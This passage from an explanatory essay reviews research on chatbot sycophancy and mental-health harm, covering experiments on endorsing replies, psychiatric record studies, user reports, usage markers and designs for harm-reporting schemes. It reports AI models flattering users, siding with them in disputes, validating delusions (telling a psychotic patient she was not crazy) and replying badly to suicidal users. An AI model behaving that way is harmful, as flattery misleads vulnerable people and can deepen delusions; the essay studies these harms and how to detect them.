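Altman attributed the serious problems to "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that this might understate the risk, because studies suggest that 5 to 15 per cent of people could be prone to delusional thinking. Even if they are right, the cases would be an early warning of harm to everyone else only if sycophancy also affected people who are not prone to delusions.

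*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) provides the main evidence. It first showed that sycophancy was widespread: eleven language models endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than humans did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where other readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time.

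They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. The researchers also varied how human the reply sounded, or whether participants believed a person had written it, but neither significantly affected the main results. In the third experiment, participants spent eight turns discussing a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. The table shows the effect of endorsement compared with disapproval, on seven-point scales.

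| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, stated source varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Live chat about a real conflict | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. Of those who had received disapproving replies, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received endorsing ones. Yet participants trusted the endorsing replies more and were 13 per cent more willing to return for similar advice after receiving them.

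The effects persisted when Cheng and colleagues accounted for participants' demographics, personality and attitudes to AI, and they conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible. Their analysis does not compare people prone to psychosis with everyone else, so it can't show whether vulnerable users are affected more. But if the process behind the delusions applies broadly, as Dohnány and colleagues think, one would expect many people to become slightly more certain.

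The size of the effect is harder to interpret because the experiments had no neutral comparison. In the live chat, participants' average rating of how right they were was about 4.2 after the chatbot disapproved of their actions and 5.2 after it endorsed them. If the same people would have scored 5.2 without talking to a chatbot, the sycophantic version had no effect on the rating and the critical one lowered it. The researchers acknowledge this, and say participants often took supposedly neutral replies as approval.

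Studies with other comparisons have found weaker effects or none. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) compared a sycophantic chatbot with an impartial one. In a three-week trial with 1,364 participants across all groups, users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 out of 7, against 5.70) but spent no less time with other people. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic chatbot made them no more likely to blame the other person in a conflict, and no worse at considering that person's point of view. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found came from the disapproving replies, though the two studies asked different questions and do not directly contradict each other. Cheng and Lee also worked on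 this study.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, had 1,500 people make choices from a set of 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. Some then decided alone, while others talked to an ordinary chatbot or to one told to be more sycophantic. The ordinary chatbot gave 63 per cent more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than those who decided alone. Conlon and Schwardmann also asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82 per cent expected the chatbot to push people apart.

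Greater sycophancy weakened this benefit but did not make people's choices more extreme than they would have been without a chatbot. It also made the chatbot seem less useful and less enjoyable, whereas Cheng's participants preferred to be endorsed. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people learn to discount the level of flattery they are used to and are misled mainly when a chatbot exceeds it. If so, a sudden increase in flattery, as with HH, may be riskier than a constant level.

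The evidence on political attitudes is similar. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites an experiment in which sycophantic conversations made political attitudes more extreme and more certain. But Conlon and Schwardmann point to research on four polarised issues in which standard models had no effect on people's attitudes, though models that the researchers had made explicitly sycophantic, or the opposite, sometimes did.

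The 2025 cases did reveal a fault that everyone was exposed to. It probably has mild effects on how ordinary users judge their own quarrels, but it does not seem to distort most of their other decisions, and none of these experiments shows them moving towards delusion. The effects on ordinary users may have begun no later than the severe cases, because the sycophantic chatbot in the live experiment endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. But vulnerable users helped people recognise the fault earlier. The strange emails came about seven months before Cheng and colleagues released their first results in October 2025.

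### Reasons to distrust the timeline

The early warnings were less alike than they look in hindsight. Replika's users were attached to their companions and afraid of losing them, Tessa gave diet advice, and the lawsuit over Setzer's death described isolation and an abusive relationship. Only Østergaard predicted delusions. Someone trying to guess in January 2025 what would go wrong next would have had to choose among all of these possibilities and others that did not happen. OpenAI's study with MIT, for example, began with concern about a new humanlike voice, because outside testers had told it "I'll miss you", but the voice turned out to make no difference.

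The interviews may make the warnings seem clearer than they were. Employees spoke to the Times after the lawsuits. By then they knew which worries had proved important and had less reason to recall the others. Krueger told the paper that some of the harm "was not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". Eight US states made a similar allegation when they sued OpenAI in October 2026, according to Open Magazine's *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*. But a company can foresee that chatbots might hurt vulnerable people without knowing which version will do so, or when.

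Growth in use would have produced more cases even if ChatGPT had not changed. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the end of April, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and 800 million by the autumn. At a constant rate of harm, this growth would mean 60 per cent more cases. Some users would also have become ill without ChatGPT. If one in 5,000 developed a psychotic illness each year for unrelated reasons, there would be about 1,900 new cases a week among 500 million users and 3,100 among 800 million. Many of these people would have talked to ChatGPT about their beliefs.

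Publicity also complicates the count. Dolan reports that monthly views of Østergaard's 2023 editorial rose from roughly 100 to more than 1,300 between May and June 2025. Much of that rise must reflect news coverage, because ChatGPT's use did not grow thirteenfold in a month. The coverage also encouraged families to come forward with cases that had begun earlier.

OpenAI was also changing several things at once. On 10 April, between the releases of GG and HH, it began letting ChatGPT draw on paying users' past conversations. This meant the chatbot could build on a theory a user had described last week without the user explaining it again. OpenAI says memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but it has no evidence of a general effect. This feature can't explain the March emails, which came before it. It could have contributed to the later cases, but published counts aren't enough to separate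 its effect from those of GG, HH and the growing number of users.

Even the March emails may be weaker evidence than they now appear. Kwon described the behaviour as new, but the head of a famous technology company presumably gets strange messages every month. OpenAI has not said how many such messages arrived in January or February, so outsiders cannot tell whether March was unusual.

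## Finding out whether the people at risk can be identified beforehand

Sentinel surveillance requires someone to pick out a group before its members come to harm. Nobody had been watching the people who sent strange emails to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025. If they were vulnerable, that became visible only when they wrote in.

Several research teams have since described users who were harmed. Each team had access to only certain kinds of people, so the typical harmed user appears to be an established psychiatric patient in one study and someone with no recorded psychiatric history in another.

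### Psychiatric patients in Denmark and Tennessee

Østergaard, the psychiatrist who predicted chatbot delusions in 2023, later looked for them in Danish medical records with two colleagues. Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, reports that they searched more than ten million clinical notes on nearly 54,000 patients whom the Psychiatric Services of the Central Denmark Region treated between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings, which they collected by asking ChatGPT how people misspell its name.

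The researchers found 181 notes about 126 patients and judged that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of them. Delusions had worsened in 11 patients, six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness.

Everyone in the records was a psychiatric patient, including the 38, so the study can't show whether mentally ill people suffer more harm than others. It also can't show that anyone could have picked out the 38 in advance, because the service provides emergency care and a person could enter its records on the day of a first crisis.

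The 38 cases amount to about seven per 10,000 patients, which is probably a large underestimate. Danish doctors did not routinely ask about chatbots, and Østergaard calls the recorded cases "the tip of the iceberg" in Aarhus University's *New research*. Patients may not volunteer the information either. According to *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, 63.3 per cent of young Americans who had used a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody.

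Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee. Among those with a diagnosed psychotic disorder, they found 73 whose notes mentioned AI. Chatbot use appeared to have worsened the psychosis in 28 of these patients. Another 17 had used AI harmlessly, for example to find recipes, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use.

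| Recorded history | Psychosis apparently worsened by chatbot use (28 patients) | Other patients whose notes mentioned AI (45) |
|---|---|---|
| In a first psychotic episode | 17 (61%) | 11 (24%) |
| Earlier outpatient treatment | 24 (86%) | 38 (84%) |
| Earlier psychiatric medication | 25 (89%) | 40 (89%) |
| Earlier psychiatric hospital stay | 16 (57%) | 36 (80%) |

People have often seen a psychiatrist before their first psychotic episode, so the top row doesn't show that most of the affected patients were new to psychiatry. Only four of the 28 patients had no history of outpatient treatment, so at least 13 of the 17 first-episode patients must have had some. By the same reasoning, at least five of the 17 had already stayed in a psychiatric hospital. These counts would be too high if some of the treatment listed as history began with the episode itself.

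Screening only for a past psychotic episode would have missed 17 of the 28 patients. Screening for any past outpatient treatment would have caught 24, but it would have flagged the comparison patients at almost exactly the same rate. Treatment history therefore does little to identify which psychiatric patients a chatbot will harm.

Bergson and colleagues suggest that people are especially vulnerable early in a psychotic illness. That is plausible, but doctors also tend to take the fullest history when a patient first becomes psychotic, and may look harder for a cause. As a result, they could easily record a chatbot's role then but overlook it in a later relapse.

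The researchers also judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 cases, and had triggered new symptoms in a previously healthy person in only three. Their categories have not been clinically validated, but these judgments, together with the many first episodes, suggest that a typical patient was already becoming ill but had not yet been diagnosed with psychosis.

People at high risk of psychosis are hard to identify beforehand. Specialist clinics for them see only a minority of those who go on to have a first episode. HMP Global Learning Network's *AI-Based Prediction Tool Flags Psychotic and Bipolar Disorder Risk* describes a statistical model that uses British health records to estimate a patient's risk of developing either kind of disorder over the next six years. Given one patient who will develop such a disorder and one who won't, it assigns the higher risk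 to the right patient about 80 per cent of the time. Yet it would detect only about three more early cases per 100 patients screened than standard assessment. It also predicts illness in general, not harm from chatbots, and needs health records that chatbot companies don't have.

### Reports from users and their families

People who never see a psychiatrist can still report what happened to them. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collected such reports through its website between August 2025 and February 2026. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed 185 of them, 95 from the affected users and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others. Pairs of raters with clinical experience read each report and judged that 102 described delusions.

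Overall, 32.4 per cent of the reports mentioned a previous psychiatric diagnosis and 5.9 per cent a psychotic disorder. These figures don't show that the other two-thirds of the affected people had been mentally well, because the form for second-hand accounts did not ask about diagnoses. A psychiatric diagnosis appears in 54.7 per cent of the first-hand accounts but only 8.9 per cent of the second-hand ones, where somebody mentioned it without being asked.

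The same form did include a question about whether the person had become isolated. Isolation appeared in 84.4 per cent of second-hand reports and 30.5 per cent of first-hand ones, though some of that gap may also come from the form.

The first-hand figure is therefore the better guide to earlier diagnoses, though it may not hold for the second-hand reports, which make up the other half. Those cases look more severe. Delusions appeared in 62 per cent of them, compared with 48 per cent of first-hand accounts, and loss of insight in 60 per cent, compared with 22 per cent. A person who still believes a delusion has little reason to report it as an injury. The users who reported their own cases may have been those who already knew something about mental illness, perhaps because they had been treated for it.

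Raters suspected a first mental illness in 59 per cent of second-hand accounts and 32 per cent of first-hand ones. This is weak evidence that the more severe cases more often involved people with no history of mental illness. The raters agreed poorly on this question, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Any illness is also likely to look new if nobody has asked about earlier ones.

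Even among people who reported for themselves, only eight of 95 had a psychotic disorder. Everyone in the Vanderbilt study had one because the researchers excluded people who didn't. Neither proportion shows how common psychotic disorders are among all injured users. The support group heard only from people who had found it and blamed a chatbot, and news coverage probably influenced both who found the group and who blamed a chatbot.

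Researchers could in principle use these reports to test whether vulnerable users suffer harm earlier, by comparing when harm began in people with and without a previous diagnosis. But only 86 reports gave a date, and 53 of those were second-hand, so nobody had asked about diagnoses in most of the dated cases.

### Heavy use as a cause and a symptom

A chatbot company knows little about its users' medical histories, but it knows how much they use its product. A month-long trial by OpenAI and MIT seemed to support treating heavy use as a sign of vulnerability. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants in the trial who spent more time on ChatGPT each day ended up lonelier, saw less of other people and were more emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

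The researchers randomly assigned whether people typed or spoke to ChatGPT and what they discussed. They did not assign how long people used it beyond a minimum of five minutes a day, so, as in an ordinary survey, the link between time spent and outcomes may not be causal. The study also had no comparison group without a chatbot.

Lonely people may spend more hours talking to a chatbot, and those hours may make them lonelier by replacing evenings with friends. Both can happen to the same person, and the effects can build over months. Cause and effect are also hard to separate in psychosis, because someone who is becoming manic sleeps little and so has more time to talk to a chatbot. In UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, the psychiatrist Karthik Sarma calls this a "chicken and egg" problem.

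The trial contains hints that socialising affects ChatGPT use and that ChatGPT use affects socialising. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) reports that people who socialised less at the start went on to use ChatGPT slightly more (correlation −0.09), and that longer use went with a decline in socialising (correlation −0.22). Yet the people who had socialised least at the start tended to socialise slightly more by the end. That may be regression to the mean, since anyone who fills in a questionnaire during an unusually solitary week will probably report more socialising a month later, whatever they do in between.

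A correlation of −0.22 means that time spent on ChatGPT accounted for less than 5 per cent of the variation in how people's social lives changed, so usage time would be a poor way to identify individuals at risk. Use in the trial was also light. The average was about five minutes a day and the maximum was under 28, whereas Morrin and colleagues counted use as intensive only if it filled most waking hours or involved repeated sessions that lasted eight hours or more, or overnight. Fewer than two in five of the 2,539 people recruited completed the study.

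The companion survey of 4,076 ChatGPT users is less alarming than the trial. People who had been among the 1,000 heaviest users of ChatGPT's voice mode on at least one day gave only slightly different answers from a random sample of voice users. Software that searched conversations for emotional content found a clearer pattern. Among about 6,000 of the heaviest users, most rarely or never showed signs such as seeking support or expressing affection, but the tenth who showed them most often did so regularly. Monitoring all heavy users would therefore mostly capture people with little or no emotional involvement.

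*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang et al., November 2026) gives better evidence that use is partly a cause of loneliness. The researchers randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by 0.10 standard deviations and met more people in person. Most participants had used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had started asking friends or colleagues questions they would otherwise have asked the chatbot.

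The benefit did not depend on how many hours a day people had been using AI, but it was larger for those who had had a ChatGPT account longer. Perhaps the chatbot had replaced more of their contact with other people. But people chose when to open their accounts, and early adopters may differ from later ones in other ways. The effect was also small and confined to their social lives, with no significant change in mood or general well-being, so it is weak evidence about who is at risk of a crisis.

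*Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) followed users of Character.AI for about a year. How intensively people used it at the start did not directly predict their well-being at the end. People who were still using it intensively a year later had lower well-being, and this difference was mostly accounted for by their spending less time with others in person. The final survey measured later use, time with others and well-being together, so it is unclear which changed first. Only 439 of the 1,182 participants answered that survey, and those who fared worst may have been the least likely to reply. Still, a single early measurement of use seems to predict later well-being poorly.

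A habit can be associated with depression and still be a poor way to identify depressed people. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people and found at least moderate depression in 32 per cent of those who used AI daily and 26 per cent of the rest. They say depression could equally be leading people to use AI more. A company that monitored only the 2,152 daily users would have reached 688 of the 5,485 depressed people in the survey, or 13 per cent, and two-thirds of the people it monitored would not have been depressed.

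### Diagnosis

Whether a marker is good enough depends on its purpose. A company that wants to protect vulnerable users needs to find nearly all of them, but for an early warning it needs only a group in which harm is common enough to show up quickly, even if most harm happens outside that group.

Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 users and 100 of them will come to serious harm. Suppose also that those 100 resemble the people who sent first-hand reports to the Human Line Project, and that 25 per cent of all users have a psychiatric diagnosis and 1 per cent have a psychotic disorder.

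| Group watched | People in the group | Injured people included | Injuries per 10,000 | People to follow for a 95% chance of including an injury |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All users | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.0 | 30,000 |
| Any psychiatric diagnosis | 250,000 | 55 | 2.2 | 13,700 |
| Psychotic disorder | 10,000 | 8 | 8.4 | 3,600 |

The psychotic disorder marker is a very poor way to protect people, since it leaves out 92 of the 100. It is still the most efficient of the three for early warning, because following 3,600 people gives as much warning as following 30,000.

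But people with psychotic disorders also relapse for other reasons. If 2,000 of the 10,000 would relapse in a year anyway, that number would vary by about 40 from chance alone, so doctors would not notice eight more cases unless they asked each patient about chatbots. A first psychosis in someone with only a history of anxiety is rarer and so more informative, much as *Pneumocystis* pneumonia stood out in haemophilia patients because they had almost never had it before. The larger group in the middle row may therefore be worth the extra effort for an early warning.

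It would also include very many people who come to no harm. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites surveys of adults with a past or present mental health condition, in which 49 per cent of American respondents and 38 per cent of Dutch respondents had used AI to talk about their mental health. Most of them presumably found it harmless or useful.

Diagnosis works best for patients whom a clinic already sees often. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man in a programme for first-episode psychosis who improved little in his first six weeks on medication. His parents noticed he was becoming secretive and spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. His doctors could have asked about chatbots from the first appointment.

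### Age

Looking only for teenagers would probably miss many of the people at risk, even though age is easy to ask for and the best-known deaths involved teenagers. Of the 171 people in the Human Line Project reports whose age was known, only 13 were under 18, and the median age was 35. The affected Vanderbilt patients ranged from 17 to 66. In Fang and colleagues' trial, older participants were slightly more likely to become emotionally dependent on the chatbot.

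Perlis and colleagues found the strongest link between daily AI use and depression in people aged 45 to 64, whose odds of at least moderate depression were 54 per cent higher if they used AI daily. They found no significant link at ages 18 to 24, but only 214 people in that group used AI daily, so the study could have missed a moderate effect.

None of this shows that teenagers are safe. Adults may be more likely to find a support group, and 12 of the 13 reports about minors came from the minors themselves, so parents may not have known. Watching teenagers is a sensible way to learn about harm to teenagers, but it would have missed most of the cases recorded so far.

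### Life situation

Some people become vulnerable for only a few days. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes Ms. A, a 26-year-old medical professional with no history of psychosis or mania. She had depression, anxiety and attention-deficit hyperactivity disorder, for which she took a stimulant, and her brother had died three years earlier. After building up a 36-hour sleep deficit while on call, she began using GPT-4o, partly to find out whether her brother had left behind an AI version of himself. Over another sleepless night she became convinced that he had, the chatbot told her she was not crazy, and a few hours later she was in a psychiatric hospital.

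She recovered in a week. Three months later, after stopping antipsychotic medication, restarting the stimulant and losing sleep on a flight, she became psychotic again while using ChatGPT.

A list of people with psychotic disorders would not have included her before her first episode. A wider list of psychiatric patients would have, along with millions of others. Lost sleep came closest to showing when she was at risk, but doctors on call lose sleep constantly, and few of them become deluded. Her bereavement was too old to meet most definitions of a recent loss. Because several causes acted together, it is also impossible to know whether she would have fallen ill without the chatbot. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* reports a similar problem in a patient whose psychosis it attributes mainly to other causes.

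Loneliness can also be temporary. In *Loneliness patterns across time and subsequent risk of psychotic experiences*, adolescents with persistent loneliness had a higher risk of later psychotic experiences, but those whose loneliness ended between the ages of 12 and 14 no longer had this higher risk. A list of lonely users would therefore need constant updating.

### Pattern of use

Morrin and colleagues recorded intensive use in only 42 of the 185 reports. The true number was probably higher, because many accounts did not mention hours of use. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) avoids relying on memory by analysing the chat logs of 19 affected users, whose 4,761 conversations contained about 391,000 messages. That is an average of over 20,000 messages per person and 82 per conversation. But half of the conversations had 14 messages or fewer, so a monitor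 who sampled a few at random would often have seen nothing unusual in their length.

The study had no comparison group of equally heavy users who stayed well, so there is no way to know how many novelists and programmers a threshold of 20,000 messages would also flag. Anthropic's researchers rated vulnerability from what users wrote, which could distinguish a novelist from a person in crisis, but only after the person's messages showed signs of the crisis.

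Changes in a person's use may be more informative than their total use. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* argues that risk usually builds over days or weeks, and that compulsive use, disturbed sleep and withdrawal from other people may come before a severe breakdown. A user who normally stops at 11 p.m. but has talked until 4 a.m. five nights in a row has changed their habits, even if their monthly total is unremarkable. The change could be an early symptom of a problem with some other cause, or the user could have a deadline at work. Whether the heavy use or the problem came first matters less for a warning system, provided the change appears early enough to be useful.

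| Marker | Would catch | Would miss | Would wrongly include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known psychotic disorder | Patients such as the 19-year-old in the first-episode programme | 17 of the 28 affected Vanderbilt patients | Stable patients who use chatbots for recipes |
| Any psychiatric history | At least 25 of those 28 patients, and Ms. A | People who never sought help | A large share of all users |
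| Age under 18 | Harms particular to teenagers | 158 of 171 Human Line Project cases of known age | Most teenagers |
| Lost sleep, grief or another crisis | Ms. A, for a day or two | Crises the user keeps private | Night workers, new parents and most mourners |
| High total use | Users with months of long conversations | Ms. A, who was new to chatbots | Programmers, writers and some lonely people who are coping |
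| Sudden change in use | Users whose habits shift over days or weeks | Harm that builds up at a steady level of use | People with deadlines or a new hobby |

Ms. A's case shows that a change in use might give little warning. A company would have had no past habits to compare hers with, and the night her use would have looked alarming ended with her in hospital.

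## Choosing where to collect reports and observations

When Ms. A reached hospital, her doctors could see that she was deluded, and OpenAI had the conversation in which the chatbot told her she was not crazy, but neither had both pieces of information. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general problem. Clinicians see the patients but can't examine the models, developers have the conversations but lack the clinical knowledge to interpret them, and regulators can force changes but have no signal to act on.

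The table compares places to look for harm. "Speed" is the usual time between an injury and when someone could count it.

| Source | People covered | Speed | Denominator | Main distortions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports by users and families | People who blame a chatbot and know where to report it | Days to months | None | Publicity; people who still believe a delusion rarely report it |
| Reports by clinicians | Patients whose doctor asked about chatbots | Weeks to months | None, unless clinics count everyone they asked | Doctors look for harms they have already heard of |
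| Health records | Everyone a health service treats | Months to years | Patients, but not chatbot users | Notes omit chatbots if nobody raised the subject |
| Crisis lines | Callers in acute distress | Hours | Calls, but often not people | Anonymous and repeat callers; little follow-up |
| Emergency departments | People in severe crisis | Hours to days | Visits, but not chatbot users | Staff have little time to ask; mild harm never arrives |
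| Company logs | All users of one product | Hours | Users and conversations | Errors in the detection software; no view of life offline |
| News and court filings | Mostly deaths and other dramatic cases | Months to years | None | Lawsuits, repeated coverage, one-sided evidence |
| Consenting panels | At-risk people who agree to take part | Days to weeks, once running | Everyone in the panel | Volunteers differ from refusers; questions may change behaviour |

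Hospitals and companies have different denominators for calculating rates of harm. A hospital knows how many patients it treated, so it can calculate harm per patient, but it can't calculate harm per chatbot user unless it finds out how many of its patients use chatbots.

### News reports and court filings

Much of what the public knows about chatbot harms comes from journalists. Hudon (2026), in *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, reviewed 71 English and French articles that linked a chatbot to a particular person's psychiatric crisis. Of the 21 articles about minors, 19 (90.5 per cent) concerned a death, compared with 17 of the 35 (48.6 per cent) about adults under 65.

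These are percentages of articles, so they don't show that nine in ten teenagers harmed by chatbots die. The 71 articles covered only 36 cases, and a death that ten newspapers reported counts ten times. The review's abstract blurs this by giving suicide deaths as 35 of 61 "cases", when the review had only 36. If the 19 articles described three deaths and the other two described one survivor each, deaths would make up 60 per cent of the cases involving minors. Even that figure would not measure a teenager's risk, because nobody knows how many others used a chatbot without harm, or were harmed without a journalist hearing about it. Hudon warns that the review's percentages describe what was reported and don't measure risk.

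Lawsuits strongly affect which cases become news. Hudon recorded information about legal action for 45 of the articles, and 42 of those mentioned a lawsuit. A lawsuit gives a journalist names, a story and often a chat transcript, and families are presumably more likely to sue over a death than over a month of delusions. Only one of 61 articles relied mainly on police or medical records, and only four of the 71 mentioned another possible explanation for what had happened. The collection is nearly useless for testing whether vulnerable users suffer more harm, because 38 articles did not say whether the person had a history of mental illness.

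News articles also focus on minors more than the Human Line Project's reports do. Minors were the subject of 37 per cent of the articles that gave an age group, but made up only 8 per cent of the support group's cases of known age. Someone who relied on the news would therefore pay much more attention to teenagers than someone who relied on the support group.

Hudon's collection can't show when the problem began either. The search covered articles from November 2022 on, but the earliest one included is from 16 September 2025, eleven months after Sewell Setzer's mother sued Character.AI. Hudon screened only the first 100 Google News results for each search, which probably left out older coverage.

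Court filings are even slower, but they can reveal documents that would otherwise stay secret. Filings revealed documents about Meta's Project Mercury five years after the experiment. Lawyers choose the evidence in these filings to help their client.

### Counting incidents in databases

Several organisations collect news reports of AI harms in searchable databases. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) searched two of them for American incidents in which a chatbot had encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. The OECD's database had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025.

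Most of these entries were duplicates or articles about the problem in general. After the researchers removed them, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Cases had tripled, and entries per case had risen from 8 to about 26. These two increases multiply to give the almost tenfold rise in the raw count, so about half of the growth, in proportional terms, came from heavier coverage.

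The other half may not show that chatbots became more dangerous. If each of the four cases had been equally likely to fall in either year, there would have been about a 31 per cent chance of at least three falling in 2025. Mengesha and colleagues also estimate that the number of conversations in which Americans sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm tripled, from about 4 million to 12 million. Attention and growth in use could therefore explain the whole rise. Attention may also have helped the three 2025 cases reach the database, since a family that has read about one lawsuit is more likely to examine a relative's chat history.

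In the second source, the AI Incident Database, the number of harms depends heavily on what counts as one incident. Matching entries rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025, but the estimated number of harms in them rose from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of the increase came from two entries, a statement by OpenAI about how many of its users showed signs of suicidal thinking and an assessment of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm. To avoid such jumps, Mengesha and colleagues recommend deciding before counting which people or conversations to include, what exposes them to the danger, which event counts as harm, and what period to cover.

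They then estimated that the number of these conversations in which chatbots gave bad replies rose from 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. The total number of conversations had tripled, so on these figures total harm grew even though the proportion with bad replies fell from 60 per cent to about a third.

The estimate is fragile because it applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbot and assumes that the share of users in suicidal crisis was the same in both years. The rate of bad replies comes from OpenAI's tests on "challenging" conversations, and may be lower in ordinary ones. Mengesha and colleagues themselves calculate a 59 per cent chance that use rose while the risk per conversation fell, and a 32 per cent chance that the data support no conclusion.

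### Company logs

Only a chatbot's developer can count everyone who uses it. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that each week 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's 800 million users (about 560,000 people) showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15 per cent (about 1.2 million) had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. Au Yeung and colleagues point out that nobody outside the company had validated these figures.

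These figures count people in trouble, many of whom would have been so without ChatGPT. They are also sensitive to small errors in the detection software. If it wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, about 400,000 of the 560,000 people counted as having possible psychosis or mania would have been flagged by mistake.

Logs are much better for comparing one week with the next, or users of one version with users of another, as OpenAI could have done in its April 2025 trials. For a fair comparison, a company has to apply the same detection software to both groups. When it improves the software, it should run the old and new software side by side for a while, or better detection may look like a rise in harm.

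A chat log ends when the user closes the app, so the company can't tell whether a person who stops writing has recovered, switched to another chatbot or gone into hospital.

### Clinics, emergency departments and crisis lines

In *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, Reiter says that data from healthcare providers is probably the best way to get a representative picture, although providers may hesitate to share it for fear of lawsuits or damage to their reputation. The Danish and Tennessee studies show that the main weakness of existing records is that they mention chatbots only when somebody happened to bring them up.

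Au Yeung and colleagues propose that doctors routinely ask patients about chatbot use, as they already ask about drugs and alcohol. This "technological history" would cover which chatbots the patient uses, for how long and at what hours, how attached the patient has become, whether the replies have influenced important decisions, and what happens when the patient stops. The last question resembles stopping a suspect medicine to see whether symptoms improve. With the patient's consent, the doctor could also read the conversations.

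Answers about chatbot use are much more useful if staff ask every patient. Suppose an emergency department finds that 40 per cent of its patients with psychosis use a chatbot every day. This figure means little until the department has also asked patients of similar age with broken ankles, who might use chatbots just as often.

Many American emergency departments already send brief records of visits to health agencies within a day or so. To help detect AI harms, those records would have to include patients' answers to a question about chatbots. Crisis lines could ask the same question, but where callers are anonymous, one person who calls thirty times can be counted as thirty people. Both services would miss harms that build up without an emergency, such as emotional dependence and lost skills.

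### Panels of people who agree to take part

A consenting panel is a group of at-risk people who agree to let researchers follow them. The American haemophilia centres did something similar when they tested patients' blood for new infections. The closest example for chatbots is a study UCSF planned with Stanford University to compare psychiatric patients' chat logs with their medical histories and treatment records. The study would bring together the two kinds of information that were separate when Ms. A fell ill. Karthik Sarma, one of the psychiatrists involved, hopes to find patterns in the logs that predict a crisis. Because the participants are already patients, the study can't directly show how to spot people before their first contact with psychiatry.

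Severe harm is too rare for a small panel to catch reliably. At the rate in the earlier invented example, a panel of 1,000 users with psychotic disorders would have only a 57 per cent chance of including at least one injured person. Safety trials have the same problem. Reiter describes a trial in which 100 patients talked to a Google system before a medical appointment while doctors monitored the sessions. The doctors never had to stop a session, but a trial of that size would usually miss a rare harm.

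A panel should therefore measure changes that are more common than a breakdown and may come before it, such as lost sleep, late-night use, growing certainty about an unusual belief, and less time with other people. It should also ask a comparison group of ordinary users the same questions. If the panel records when these changes happen in both groups, researchers could test whether vulnerable users are harmed earlier and whether their problems predict other people's. None of the other sources in the table is well suited to this, because none routinely follows both groups and records how each person is doing outside the conversation.

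Panels have their own biases. People who fear surveillance are likely to refuse to join, so a panel may include too few people with paranoid delusions. Participants who answer a question about sleep every week may start going to bed earlier, which would make the chatbot look safer than it is.

### How a reporting scheme works

Britain set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964, after thalidomide. Doctors, pharmacists and patients who suspect that a medicine has caused harm can report it without proof. The regulator, now the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), looks for combinations of medicine and reaction that turn up unexpectedly often. It investigates these and may change a warning, restrict a medicine or withdraw it. Pooling the reports can connect cases that seemed like isolated bad luck to the doctors who saw them. The reports don't show how common a reaction is,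 because many people never report theirs.

A form for chatbots would need extra questions because a chatbot, unlike a pill, can change overnight. OpenAI's most flattering version of GPT-4o lasted a few days, so a report listing "ChatGPT, spring 2025" would not show whether the person had used it. The form should record the product, the model if known, the dates and hours of use, and whether the chatbot could remember earlier conversations.

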